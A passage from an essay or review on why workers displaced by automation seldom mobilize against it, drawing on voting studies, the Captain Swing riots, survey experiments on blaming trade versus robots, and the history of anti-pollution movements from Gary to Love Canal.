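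The effect is also less certain than the calculation makes it look. Robots are so concentrated in the car industry that anything else that moved voters in car-making areas in 2016, such as Trump's attacks on trade deals, could look like an effect of robots. Frey and colleagues tried to exclude such influences by predicting American robot adoption from European adoption. In the strictest version of that test, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Their preferred estimate uses the industries each area had in 1980, but it still relies on American robot purchases.

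Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied how individuals voted in elections across 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each person's exposure to automation from the occupations someone with similar characteristics would probably have had before the robots came, how easily machines could do that work, and how fast the person's country was adopting robots. They did not use people's current jobs because automation may already have changed them. For example, a young man who would once have joined a car plant may now be delivering parcels, a job that looks safe from robots.

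People at the 75th percentile of this measure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where all three researchers worked. That difference is large because average support for such parties in the sample was only about 5 percent. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism, fear of losing status and exposure to globalization. Dolan (2022), in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, reports that support for the radical left also rose, but by significantly less.

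Colantone concluded that the losers from globalization and automation vote in similar ways. This is a problem for the idea that voters need a foreign culprit, since automation had none and still produced a backlash. It is less of a problem if the backlash was redirected, as it clearly was in the American case. Frey and colleagues note that Trump barely mentioned technology in the campaign, while promising to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs that machines had taken over long before. The evidence from Europe is less clear. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig wrote in *We Were the Robots* (2019), an earlier version of their study, that nationalist platforms offered workers a broad promise of protection that included taxes on companies that adopt robots as well as tariffs. But Gallego and Kurer cite research showing that digital technology is a marginal issue in party manifestos, and that most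 parties that discuss it want to speed up its adoption.

The same working paper considers why these voters did not turn to the left, which had traditionally offered to compensate people who lost their jobs. It suggests that these promises had become less believable as budgets tightened and the main parties' welfare policies converged, and that automation had weakened the unions that used to connect factory workers to left-wing parties. In the interview with Dolan, Stanig said the team suspected that the decline of unions mattered but was still collecting data to test this. If this is correct, the form of the backlash depended partly on which organizations were left to channel it.

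### How robots can produce both abstention and backlash

Lower turnout is compatible with a higher vote share for Trump, because a party's share can rise without anyone switching to it. Suppose a county has 1,000 voters who split evenly between two parties. If 20 Democrats lose their jobs, lose interest in politics and stay home, the Republicans' share rises from 50 to 51 percent, because their 500 votes are now out of 980. Researchers cannot distinguish this from persuasion using county results, so some of what Frey and colleagues found may be abstention.

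Abstention does not explain the European survey results as easily, because they show which individuals voted for the radical right. The effect of automation may instead depend on how much people have already lost. Kurer followed routine workers in Germany, Britain and Switzerland over time. Those who became unemployed tended to withdraw from politics, while those who held on to threatened jobs were particularly likely to vote for right-wing populists. A separate study of western Europe similarly found that people whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more likely to vote for the populist right if they were just managing financially, but not if they were already struggling.

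Abstention and support for populists may also start from the same feeling. In the 2019 paper, Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident in their own ability to influence politics. Someone who feels this way might reasonably stay home or vote for a party that promises to remove the people in charge. The choice may depend on whether such a party is on the ballot, though Gallego and Kurer say few studies have examined when automation leads to abstention and when it leads to populism.

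### Why workers may not blame technology

Economists generally consider technology a more important cause of middle-income job losses than offshoring or competition from immigrants. The workers affected may still blame trade or immigration, a pattern the political scientist Nicole Wu has documented among Americans at risk of automation. Gallego and Kurer give three reasons why this may happen.

Blaming outsiders may be more satisfying than blaming machines. Being replaced by a machine is hard on a person's self-esteem, while trade and immigration offer people to oppose and simple-sounding remedies, such as tariffs and border controls. The usual remedy for automation is retraining, which puts the burden on the worker. Politicians reinforce the blame on outsiders because they can win votes with it. Automation also happens gradually. A factory may add robots over twenty years, whereas a trade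 agreement or a sudden arrival of refugees is an event that newspapers can report.

Some of the people harmed may never be laid off. Research in the review found that when robots arrived in Germany, existing workers mostly kept their jobs, though their wages suffered. Factories hired fewer young people instead. A twenty-year-old who takes a worse job because the local plant isn't hiring has lost something, but may have no reason to connect the loss with a machine. In the terms of Felstiner and colleagues, the harm fails at the naming stage, which comes before blaming.

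Workers are more aware of technology's role than this account implies. In a 2014 poll of Americans aged 25 to 54 without jobs, which Frey and colleagues cite, 35 percent of those able to work said that technology replacing jobs was a major or minor reason they were not working, compared with 32 percent who said the same of jobs going overseas. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 58 percent of Americans said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper. A majority therefore supported a remedy that no major party was offering. The lack of a candidate who made an issue of automation may have mattered more than any lack of awareness.

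Candidates had reason to be cautious, because technology also benefits many voters. Gallego and Kurer call them "ordinary winners", to distinguish them from the few who get rich by founding technology companies. In Britain, workers in industries that invested in computers and communications had gradual wage increases and became more likely to vote for the governing party. In Germany, new service jobs made up for the manufacturing jobs that robots eliminated. A politician who campaigned against robots would risk alienating people whose work was getting better. Trade has winners too, but many are shoppers who save a little on each purchase, which they are less likely to notice than a raise.

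Compensating the losers may not prevent a backlash either. One comparative study in the review found that workers highly exposed to automation were no less likely to vote for populists in countries with generous early retirement or strong job protection. In Margalit's study of trade, by contrast, aid to displaced workers was associated with smaller vote losses for the president. The two studies looked at different countries and kinds of aid. But if workers do not connect their losses with automation, they may not see a pension or a training course as an answer to their problems.

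### When workers attacked the machines

English workers in the early nineteenth century did connect their losses with machines. In the Luddite risings of 1811 to 1813, textile workers smashed machines that they feared would take their jobs. Workers also sent Parliament many petitions against machines. The government sent 12,000 troops to stop the risings, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's forces in the Peninsular War in 1808. Frey and colleagues say the risings' only effect was to make the government deploy a larger army.

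There is better statistical evidence on the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, the largest wave of unrest in English history. Farm laborers earned up to half of their winter income from threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks. A horse-powered threshing machine made each laborer about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers. Laborers and village craftsmen responded with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

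In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) located threshing machines using old newspaper advertisements and surveys of farming. The probability of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes where they found a machine, compared with 13.6 percent elsewhere. The true difference may be larger, because these sources missed most machines. Advertisements had mentioned machines in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked them.

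Farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would also hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate it. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, but had not been more prone to unrest before. The soil-based estimate is more than six extra riots per extra machine, compared with less than half a riot in the simple comparison. Because the two estimates differ so much, the evidence that machines caused riots is much stronger than the evidence for how many they caused.

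The rioters knew whom to blame, and they sent landlords and farmers threatening letters signed by the mythical Captain Swing, according to Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019). So automation does not always leave people without a culprit. But knowing who owns the machine cannot be enough to mobilize people, because a modern welder also knows which company bought the robot. It was not enough in 1830 either. The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where laborers could more easily find other work, though farmers there were presumably just as easy to identify. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which laborers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth regard both results as suggestive.

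Desperation therefore explains part of the difference between 1830 and today. Threshing machines quickly took away the main winter work of the largest group of workers in most English counties, while modern automation has mostly been gradual and has affected a small part of the workforce at a time. Workers in 1830 also had other grievances, including a bad harvest and strains on poor relief. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, saying that someone will always throw a match, but the question is why the forest was dry.

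The laborers of 1830 could also win back a winter's work on a farm by breaking its threshing machine, whereas a welder who broke a robot might only make the plant close sooner. The army put down the riots and courts passed 252 death sentences, but the violence may have partly worked. An earlier working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades afterwards in the areas affected by the riots.

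## Survey experiments on who gets blamed for lost jobs

Places that lose jobs to imports differ in many other ways from places that lose them to robots, but a survey experiment can keep the layoff the same and change only its stated cause. Researchers write several versions of a short news article about a company cutting jobs, each giving a different reason for the cuts. They give each participant one version at random and ask everyone the same questions. The groups should be alike on average in age, income and politics, so if their answers differ by more than chance would allow, the stated reason must have caused the difference.

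Chugunova and colleagues used this design to ask who could have prevented the layoffs. Others have used it to learn what people want the government to do about the layoffs.

### Six reasons for closing a garment plant

For *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) wrote an article about the possible closure of a garment plant in a town called Creekstown, which put 900 jobs at risk. Their results cover 5,685 Americans, whom they recruited in summer 2018 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Six groups each read a different reason for the closure, while a control group read only about the plant's plans for the year. Participants then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, give financial help to workers who lost their jobs, or restrict garment imports. The table shows how many chose import restrictions,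 after adjusting for small differences between the groups.

| Reason for the closure | Chose import restrictions (%) |
|---|---|
| No closure mentioned (control group) | 9 |
| Bad management | 10 |
| New technology | 14 |
| Falling demand | 15 |
| Production moving to France | 23 |
| Production moving to Cambodia | 29 |
| Production moving to Cambodia, where labor abuses can be common | 29 |

The three trade versions raised support for import restrictions by 14 to 20 points, compared with 5 or 6 points for new technology or falling demand. Di Tella and Rodrik describe the response to trade as two to three times as strong, though the ratio is as high as four for some pairs of figures in the table. The France and Cambodia articles differed only in the name of the country, but the Cambodia version raised support by six points more. Mentioning unsafe workplaces and child labor did not raise it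 further. Participants may have already assumed that such abuses happen in Cambodia, or they may have cared about something else.

The bad-management version fits poorly with the idea that people act when they can name a culprit. It blamed the plant's own managers, who are easy to identify. But support for import restrictions hardly rose, and the share of people who wanted the government to do nothing fell by only 6 points, less than in any other version, compared with 13 points when production moved to Cambodia. Bad management was also the only reason that clearly increased support for payments to workers. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that people did not want to reward bad managers with tariffs, which help employers as well as employees. Participants had no option to punish the managers, so they may have blamed them without being able to express it.

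The choice of options may also exaggerate the difference between trade and technology. Respondents could choose tariffs, an obvious response to a plant moving abroad, but they could not choose to restrict machines. Support for taking some action varied much less between the versions of the article than support for tariffs did. The trade articles reduced support for payments to workers, so much of their effect was to change which kind of help people wanted.

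The response also depended heavily on which candidate people supported. Reading about trade raised support for import restrictions by 33 points among Trump supporters and 9 points among Clinton supporters. The 9-point rise made Clinton supporters as protectionist as Trump supporters in the control group. Di Tella and Rodrik take this as a sign that a campaign could easily change opinion with a simple story. But the survey ran in the year the Trump administration began raising tariffs on China, so some Trump supporters may have been repeating a position they had already heard from him.

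### Three explanations for the weaker response to automation

People might demand less action against automation than against other causes of job loss, even when it eliminates as many jobs, for at least three reasons. They may see no one to blame. They may see someone to blame but believe that nobody can stop the layoffs. Or they may have no complaint because they think replacing workers with machines is fair or good for the country.

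These explanations make different predictions. If people lack someone to blame, naming a culprit in a story about automation should make them demand more. If they lack a believable remedy, persuading them that the government is competent should do so. If they think automation is fair, neither change should do much, and opposition would grow only if people came to see automation as unjust or harmful. More than one explanation may be true, and the experiments test some more thoroughly than others.

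### Foreign robots and foreign workers

Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, come closest to adding a culprit without changing anything else about the automation. In the fall of 2020, they showed 3,154 Americans an article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. In two versions, automation replaced the workers. One attributed the technology to American firms and pictured Cisco's headquarters, while the other attributed it to firms in Europe and Asia and pictured the headquarters of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company. In the third version, the jobs moved to another state, and in the fourth, they moved abroad.

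Participants rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with raising unemployment benefits, raising tariffs on cars, and limiting companies' ability to replace workers with machines. The sum of the three ratings roughly measures how much action they wanted. This total was about 10 points higher when the jobs moved abroad than when they moved to another state. Making the robots foreign did not clearly raise the total, but it did change how participants divided their support among the three policies, as the table shows for those surveyed in October.

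| Cause of the layoffs | Limits on automation (%) | Tariffs (%) | Unemployment benefits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American robots | 28.2 | 32.3 | 39.5 |
| Foreign robots | 30.5 | 32.0 | 37.4 |
| Jobs moved to another state | 29.4 | 32.8 | 37.7 |
| Jobs moved abroad | 29.8 | 33.8 | 36.4 |

When the robots are foreign, people put more weight on restricting automation and less on benefits for laid-off workers. Chaudoin and Mangini explain this by economic nationalism, which they define as a wish for the country to make more of its own goods and import less. Tariffs serve that wish, but limits on American robots conflict with it because they hurt an industry in which the United States leads. A nationalist who wants to help laid-off workers may therefore prefer paying them benefits to restricting American robots. This objection to restrictions doesn't apply when the robots come from abroad.

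If this is right, people hesitate to restrict American robots because they value the industry that makes them, which is closer to the third explanation than to having no one to blame. However, the shifts are only about two percentage points, and one result was not as expected. People who read that jobs were moving abroad put slightly more weight on tariffs than those who read that jobs were moving to another state, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

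In an experiment in Spain in late 2018, about 3,100 working-age people read that a company would dismiss almost all its workers and move production to another region of Spain, to Portugal or to China. The experiment separately varied whether new workers or robots would do the work there. When the jobs went to workers elsewhere in Spain, 48 percent wanted the government to prevent the move, compared with 55 percent when they went to Portuguese workers and 57 percent when they went to Chinese workers. When robots did the work, support for preventing the move did not clearly increase, even if the factory went to China.

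A foreign company or location may not be enough to provoke more opposition. In both experiments, the demand for action rose when foreign people got the jobs. These workers are not really to blame, because the company made the decision in every version. But they visibly gain from someone else's loss, whereas no one appears to gain the job when a robot takes it. That visible gain seems to have much of the effect that blame is supposed to have.

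### Whether anyone could prevent the layoffs

If people thought automation was beyond human control, like the weather, they would not expect politicians to stop it. Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025) tested this in *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, using a survey of about 3,500 Americans in the winter of 2021–22. They asked each participant to imagine 1,000 layoffs at a local company that was moving production abroad, replacing workers with new technology, or going bankrupt. Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, how far they agreed that political leaders have a role in preventing such layoffs.

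Moving abroad raised agreement by 1.4 points compared with bankruptcy, and new technology raised it by 0.85. People therefore saw layoffs from automation as a political matter, though less so than layoffs from offshoring. Participants in the study by Chugunova and colleagues rarely thought the federal government could have prevented layoffs from automation, but the two findings are compatible because people can think politicians ought to prevent something while doubting that they are able to.

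In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit (2022) had 2,977 Americans, chosen to match the national population, read about a food manufacturer that was laying off a fifth of its workforce. One group got no reason for the layoffs, and a second learned that machines would replace the workers. A third group also read about the machines, but first guessed how the United States ranked on a World Bank measure of government effectiveness and then learned that it was among the best in the world in 2020.

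This improved people's opinion of the government. The third group was 5 points more likely than the first to agree that government often does a better job than people give it credit for. But it did not increase support for any of six policies: retraining, financial aid, taxes on firms, regulation of firms, tariffs and immigration limits. Support for retraining seemed to fall a little. Ladreit also found that the small minority who already considered the government very efficient became less supportive of most of these policies when they learned machines had caused the layoffs.

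These results count only against a broad version of the idea that people would demand action on automation if they trusted the government to deliver it. Someone may accept that the government delivers the mail and runs the courts well, and still believe that no government can stop companies from buying robots. A better test would describe a specific measure that had prevented layoffs from automation, then measure whether people wanted more of it. Ladreit's experiment also left little room for support to grow, because about three-quarters of the group given no reason already favored retraining and financial aid.

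### Whether people consider automation fair

Telling people that machines had caused the layoffs did not noticeably change their support for any of the three kinds of policy Ladreit measured: help for workers, taxes or rules for firms, and restrictions on trade and immigration. Ladreit's preferred explanation is partly about fairness. Participants chose between two statements: that companies are justified in replacing people with robots if they get better work at lower cost, or that there should be limits on how many jobs companies can replace. About 36 percent of participants given no reason for the layoffs said companies were justified, and the share was 4 percentage points higher among those who read about the machines.

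That is evidence that some people find automation a legitimate reason for layoffs, but about 60 percent still preferred limits. Participants also rated the job losses as equally unfair whether or not machines caused them. And giving any reason for a layoff may make it seem more justified than giving none. Ladreit's experiment did not include a version about imports or offshoring, so it cannot show that people consider automation fairer than trade, which the third explanation requires.

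Workers do not seem to lose sympathy when a machine replaces them. In a second part of the Spanish experiment, participants saw pairs of unemployed people and chose which one should have priority for a guaranteed income. They favored someone who had lost a job to technology about as often as someone whose job had moved abroad or whose company had been badly run. They strongly preferred all of these to someone dismissed for low productivity. If people accept automation, it is probably because of their views of companies or technology, not because they think the workers deserved to lose their jobs.

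Ladreit also found that people who read about the machines became more pessimistic about technology's effect on American jobs in general, but not on their own. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, found a similar gap in the United States and Germany. A majority of their respondents considered automation and digital technology a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Respondents worried less when given scientific findings about the likely effects on jobs.

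This could be a fourth reason for the weak response, since people have less cause to organize against a danger they expect to fall on someone else. But it does not explain the contrast with trade very well. Most people who answered questions about a garment plant in Creekstown were probably in no danger of losing a job to Cambodia either, but reading about such a move still raised support for import restrictions by 20 points.

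Automation increased demands on politicians in Baccini and colleagues' experiment but had almost no effect in Ladreit's. These results seem to conflict, but much of the difference probably comes from the comparison groups. Baccini and colleagues compared automation with bankruptcy, an ordinary business failure that few people expect a politician to prevent, so automation seems more like a political matter by comparison. Ladreit compared it with unexplained layoffs, for which readers probably imagined a cause. Someone who reads that a food company is restructuring may already suspect machines or cheap foreign labor. Di Tella and Rodrik's control group read about no layoffs at all, so their figure for technology includes people's reaction to the job losses themselves. The experiments therefore agree more closely than their headline results suggest. They provide little evidence that automation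 produces a stronger reaction than other causes of job loss, and where researchers compared it directly with jobs moving abroad, the reaction to automation was usually weaker.

### Anger at automation that turns on foreigners

Automation may make people more hostile to trade and immigration. In a large national survey from the 2016 election, Nicole Wu found that Americans whose occupations were at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to favor tighter immigration limits, even after accounting for education, income, party and several other influences. The pattern also held among people in jobs that imports barely affect, such as teachers and restaurant servers. Wu interpreted this as misattribution, with workers blaming foreigners for insecurity caused by technology. However, the evidence is a correlation, and people in automatable jobs may differ from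 others in ways the survey did not record.

In an experiment reported in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, Wu (2023) found that reminding people of jobs lost to technology made Republicans more likely to want tighter immigration limits and Democrats more likely to support higher tariffs. Neither policy would stop companies from automating jobs. According to Ladreit's summary of Wu's research, the reminder also increased support for restricting companies' use of new technology, but Wu reports that people remained reluctant to support such restrictions.

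The participants had just heard that technology was the cause, which suggests that misattribution doesn't explain the result. Wu argues that people like technology and do not want to give it up, so they look for another way to protect domestic workers and settle on a group they already dislike. Better information should reduce hostility to foreigners if people are mistaken about who took their jobs, but information about automation could increase it if they are knowingly choosing a substitute.

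Other experiments found no such shift. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies in which Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, gave people evidence that automation was a much bigger risk to jobs than immigration or trade. Their views on immigration and trade did not change, although Ladreit's account of the research adds that the information did correct their beliefs about how much automation threatened American jobs. Zhang concluded that economic anxiety might not be the main reason people supported Donald Trump, and that they might instead feel threatened by immigrants and foreign workers. If so, correcting people's beliefs about the causes of job losses could not remove their hostility to foreigners.

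Ladreit found no overall increase in support for tariffs and immigration limits either, and no clear difference between Republicans and Democrats. But the party comparison used a single index that combined the two policies, so it could have missed Republicans moving toward one and Democrats toward the other, as in Wu's experiment.

Ladreit does offer some evidence for misattribution. Among participants who got no reason for the layoffs, those who said a robot had once displaced them favored immigration limits considerably more than others did, and tariffs somewhat more. Among those who read that machines were the cause, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Ladreit infers that people who lose work to robots turn against foreigners partly because they do not know what caused the loss. But these participants had just said that a robot took their job, so they are an odd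 group in which to look for that mistake. They may have understood their own case and still guessed that foreign competition caused the layoffs in the article.

### From survey answers to political action

Agreeing with a policy in a survey takes a few seconds and requires no sacrifice, so the answers are weak evidence of what people would give up to get it. Respondents also answered minutes after reading a single article, and Di Tella and Rodrik leave open whether the effect on their policy preferences lasts.

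The effects are smaller when researchers ask about something closer to a vote. Baccini and colleagues also had participants rate which kinds of leader would be best at preventing the layoffs. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating of leaders with authoritarian traits, such as a willingness to use force or ignore the rules, was 5.01 when the layoffs were blamed on bankruptcy and 5.23 when they were blamed on offshoring. With automation, it was 5.06, which is indistinguishable from no change. Neither offshoring nor automation made people more favorable to political outsiders or to politicians who listen to the people. The offshoring story changed people's views of what politicians should do by 1.4 points, but their preference for authoritarian leaders by only about 0.2. *Politics and perceptions of automation risk*, the Institute for the Future of Work's summary of an American study of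 party and candidate preferences, reports that telling people their own risk of losing work to automation also seemed to have little effect on their political motivations.

An experiment also tells people the cause of a layoff, which they often don't know in ordinary life. A company may give no reason or several, and a politician may give a different one. Even after being told the cause, only 63 percent of Chaudoin and Mangini's participants could pick it from a list of four at the end of the survey. Their results would probably have been stronger if everyone had read carefully. The 63 percent figure also suggests that many people would miss the cause of a real layoff that they saw briefly in the news.

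This may be why experiments find little reaction to automation, while the election studies found that robots moved votes toward Trump and the European radical right. Someone who reads that robots replaced the workers has little reason to demand a tariff, but a worker who loses a job to a robot without knowing it, and hears every day that China is to blame, may well vote for one. Chaudoin and Mangini report that by April 2020 Trump had mentioned automation, robots or technology in 29 tweets, and trade or tariffs in at least 528. Experiments leave out this competition between explanations, which may affect votes more than the true cause of the job losses does.

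Survey questions also draw attention to subjects that respondents may not otherwise consider important. In the 2016 election survey that Wu used, researchers asked people to name the most important problem facing the country. Only three of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. People who worry about robots when asked about them may not think about them when they vote.

Di Tella and Rodrik, Chaudoin and Mangini, Ladreit, and Baccini and colleagues all surveyed people before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and most of the articles they used were about factories. Automation has become much harder to ignore since then. An office worker who has watched a chatbot do part of the job may find it easier to name a culprit, such as the chatbot's maker. To learn whether such workers would also act, researchers need to offer them a real action, such as signing a petition, and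 count how many take it.

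## Pollution: when an unseen, widely shared harm produced a movement

Air pollution has nearly every feature that should keep people from organizing against it. Some of the most dangerous gases are invisible, the illnesses they cause may take years to develop, and nobody can trace one person's bronchitis to one smokestack. In many American cities, pollution did stay out of politics for decades. Yet on April 22, 1970, between 20 and 25 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day, and Congress passed one of the strictest environmental laws in the country's history that year.

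### Why Gary waited thirteen years

The political scientist Matthew Crenson studied why some cities addressed air pollution much later than others. His book *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) compares Gary and East Chicago, neighboring Indiana cities with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not act until 1962. In *Power*, first published in 1974, the political theorist Steven Lukes (2021) treats the comparison as a model for studying political inaction.

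East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organization, whereas Gary had a strong one and a dominant employer, US Steel, which had built the town. Crenson argued that US Steel kept pollution off Gary's agenda for years almost without acting, because people expected the company to object and so did not raise the issue. When activists did raise it, executives agreed that the smoke was terrible but took no position on what to do about it. One activist later complained that "if only there had been a fight, then something might have been accomplished."

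Everyone in Gary knew where the smoke came from, but the activists had no opponent who would publicly refuse them. A visible adversary helps mobilize people only if they can act against it, and that is hard when a company expresses agreement but does nothing.

Crenson then tested the idea using interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended not to become a major issue where industry had a reputation for power, and it was also less likely to become one where industry stayed silent about it. Strong parties usually held the issue back too, because clean air goes to everyone and party machines prefer favors they can give to particular supporters. Olson and Wilson described the underlying problem, which is that the costs of cleaner air fall on a few companies while the benefits are spread over a whole city.

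Other political scientists objected to explaining why something did not happen. Nelson Polsby argued that outsiders should not pick an outcome that residents never sought and treat its absence as important. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people fail to act as a theory predicts, an observer cannot tell whether someone's power stopped them or the theory was wrong. The people of Gary, for example, may have stayed silent because they thought the wages from steel were worth the smoke.

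Lukes used Crenson's evidence to answer this objection. He argued that people would rather not be poisoned, and that similar people in neighboring East Chicago, which had no single dominant employer, chose cleaner air thirteen years sooner. Lukes acknowledges that he is assuming pollution control would not have cost residents their jobs, and people in a one-company town had reason to doubt that. According to the Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018), Carl Weigand, an air pollution official in the same part of Indiana, said in 1969 that rules sometimes went unenforced after a company simply called a councilman and mentioned that "we could move this operation." If Gary's workers did consent, they may have done so partly because they feared such a threat. East Chicago's steelworkers also had jobs to lose, but their city's whole economy did not depend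 on one company.

Pollution became an issue in Gary largely because the state or federal government might step in. Hurley's history of the city in the decades after the Second World War describes later environmental campaigns by blue-collar workers and Black residents, which manufacturers and affluent white suburbanites weakened by exploiting divisions of race and class. These campaigns make it unlikely that residents had earlier kept quiet because they were content with the smoke. They also suggest why national laws mattered so much. A company's threat to leave Gary for another town was much less effective if the same rules applied nationwide.

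### From *Silent Spring* to the Clean Air Act

An earlier deadly disaster had not led to such laws. In October 1948, smog settled over Donora, Pennsylvania, where US Steel owned a zinc works and a steel mill, and killed 20 people. The harm was sudden, the victims were identifiable, and the likely culprit was one of the best-known companies in America. Congress passed its first air pollution law seven years later, and that law did little more than fund research.

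After smog killed hundreds of Londoners in 1962, concern about air quality rose as far away as Chicago, and by 1964 the city was receiving more than 6,000 complaints a year, according to the Encyclopedia of Chicago. Residents had somewhere to complain because the city had created an air pollution department in 1959. People rarely call an office they think can do nothing, so the complaints suggest that residents thought the pollution could be reduced, as well as that it was harming them.

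Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* appeared in the same year as the London smog. Carson, a marine biologist, explained how DDT and other pesticides passed from sprayed fields into insects, birds and people. Readers could not see the chemical but could notice that robins had disappeared. Carson gave them a cause for a loss they might otherwise have blamed on a bad spring, a step that Felstiner and colleagues call naming. Chemical companies attacked her in public, which gave her readers the open fight that US Steel had denied the activists in Gary.

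On January 28, 1969, a Union Oil well blew out off Santa Barbara, California, and leaked about three million gallons of crude oil over the following weeks. Television viewers across the country saw black beaches and dying seabirds. Within days, residents formed a group called Get Oil Out. An oil spill has little in common with carbon monoxide or pesticide residue, but it let people picture pollution as something a company does to a place. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who named air and water pollution among the three problems most deserving of government attention rose from 17 percent in 1965 to 53 percent in 1970.

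Gaylord Nelson, a senator from Wisconsin, visited Santa Barbara after the spill and proposed a national day of teach-ins on the environment. *Every Day Is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2023) describes how Nelson's team turned his proposal into an event that each community could run as it liked. The organizers especially wanted students to join, so they chose a Wednesday between spring break and the end of the school year. About 2,000 colleges and 10,000 high schools took part. The large environmental groups did little to promote the day.

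Schools made it much easier to organize a large group. The students were already in one place, teachers could tell them about the event for free, and they often gave up only a day's lessons to join. Some schools closed so that everyone could pick up litter. The crowd of 20 million therefore overstates how many people mobilized politically, since people can clear a riverbank without demanding anything of anyone in power. But some participants went further. In Albion, Michigan, students sent steel cans back to the manufacturers to press them to use reusable containers. Their leader, Walt Pomeroy, went on to create a confederation that came to represent more than 100 student environmental groups.

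In the fall of 1970, some of the national organizers turned to elections and published a "Dirty Dozen" list of twelve members of Congress with poor environmental records. Seven of them lost their seats. The organizers had picked members who looked beatable, so some would probably have lost anyway. Still, voters could not vote against pollution directly, and the list gave them specific candidates to vote against in the coming election.

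Congress passed the first Clean Air Act in 1963 and a far stronger version in 1970. The 1970 act required the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits on common pollutants, and it required carmakers to cut the main exhaust gases from new cars by about 90 percent within roughly five years. Only one House member voted against the House bill, and the Senate passed its version unanimously. The magazine Undark (2020) describes the EPA as almost forced on the government by alarmed citizens.

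The 1970 law had causes besides public pressure. President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely opponent in 1972, were competing to look tougher on pollution, and Ralph Nader's researchers had just accused Muskie of being too easy on industry. Carmakers had come to prefer one federal standard to different standards in each state. Gonzalez (2005), in *The Politics of Air Pollution*, argues that locally oriented economic elites drove clean air policy. Their influence may well explain why some cities acted early, because landowners and merchants lose money when a city becomes unpleasant to live in. It explains the timing of the 1970 law less well, since these elites had the same interest in clean air in 1960. By 1970, politicians thought they had more votes to win or lose on the issue.

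### What rain on Earth Day revealed

People in towns with big Earth Day events may have cared more about the environment to begin with, so comparing those towns with others would not show what the events achieved. Hungerman and Moorthy instead compared counties by their weather on Earth Day, April 22, 1970. Rain kept some people at home that day, and it should have been unrelated to how a county's residents already felt about pollution. If people in counties where it rained cared less about the environment years later, missing Earth Day is a plausible reason.

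The clearest effect was on people who were under 20 at the time. In surveys from 1977 to 1993, 74 percent of them said the country was spending too little on the environment. An extra 4 millimeters of rain on Earth Day (about one standard deviation) lowered that share by roughly 3 percentage points. Rain on other days that April generally made no difference. For adults, the effect disappeared once the economists accounted for more features of each place, perhaps because adults mostly followed Earth Day on television.

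Hungerman and Moorthy also found more carbon monoxide in the air of places where it had rained. The difference was small, about 4% of the overall fall in carbon monoxide during the period, and became statistically significant only around 1975. They suggest it took time to appear because the students whose views had changed had to grow old enough to drive. In the analysis with the most controls, however, the result could easily be due to chance.

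The economists' most striking result is that an extra 10 millimeters of rain on Earth Day went with a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the share of babies born with congenital abnormalities in the 1980s, when the average share was only about 1 percent. That is a very large effect for one day of rain, especially since they estimate that 4 millimeters kept less than 1 percent of young people from taking part. That estimate is rough, because it relies on a survey in which only 48 people reported demonstrating in 1970. Rain may also have shortened events or reduced local news coverage, but the health result still needs more support than the one about attitudes.

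Comparing rainy and dry counties cannot measure Earth Day's national effects. If the crowds persuaded Congress to pass the Clean Air Act, for example, the air would have improved in both kinds of county, and the comparison would miss that effect. The attitude result suggests that one day of inexpensive, local activity changed the opinions of the children who took part for a decade or more, which is evidence against the common view of Earth Day as a passing enthusiasm.

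### Love Canal

Chemical waste was still an abstract problem for most Americans in the mid-1970s. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company had buried about 21,000 tons of it in an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York. Hooker then sold the land to the local school board for one dollar, in a deed that mentioned the chemicals and disclaimed responsibility for injuries. The board built an elementary school there, and developers built houses around it. After several wet years, chemicals began seeping into basements and gardens.

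Residents had put up with odd smells and rashes without connecting them. They learned from the *Niagara Gazette* what lay under the school, and in 1978 Lois Gibbs, whose son had developed seizures after starting kindergarten there, began going door to door with a petition. She found that other families had been worrying separately about miscarriages, birth defects and sick children. Residents mapped the illnesses and came to see them as having a common cause, because the cases seemed to follow old streambeds running out from the canal.

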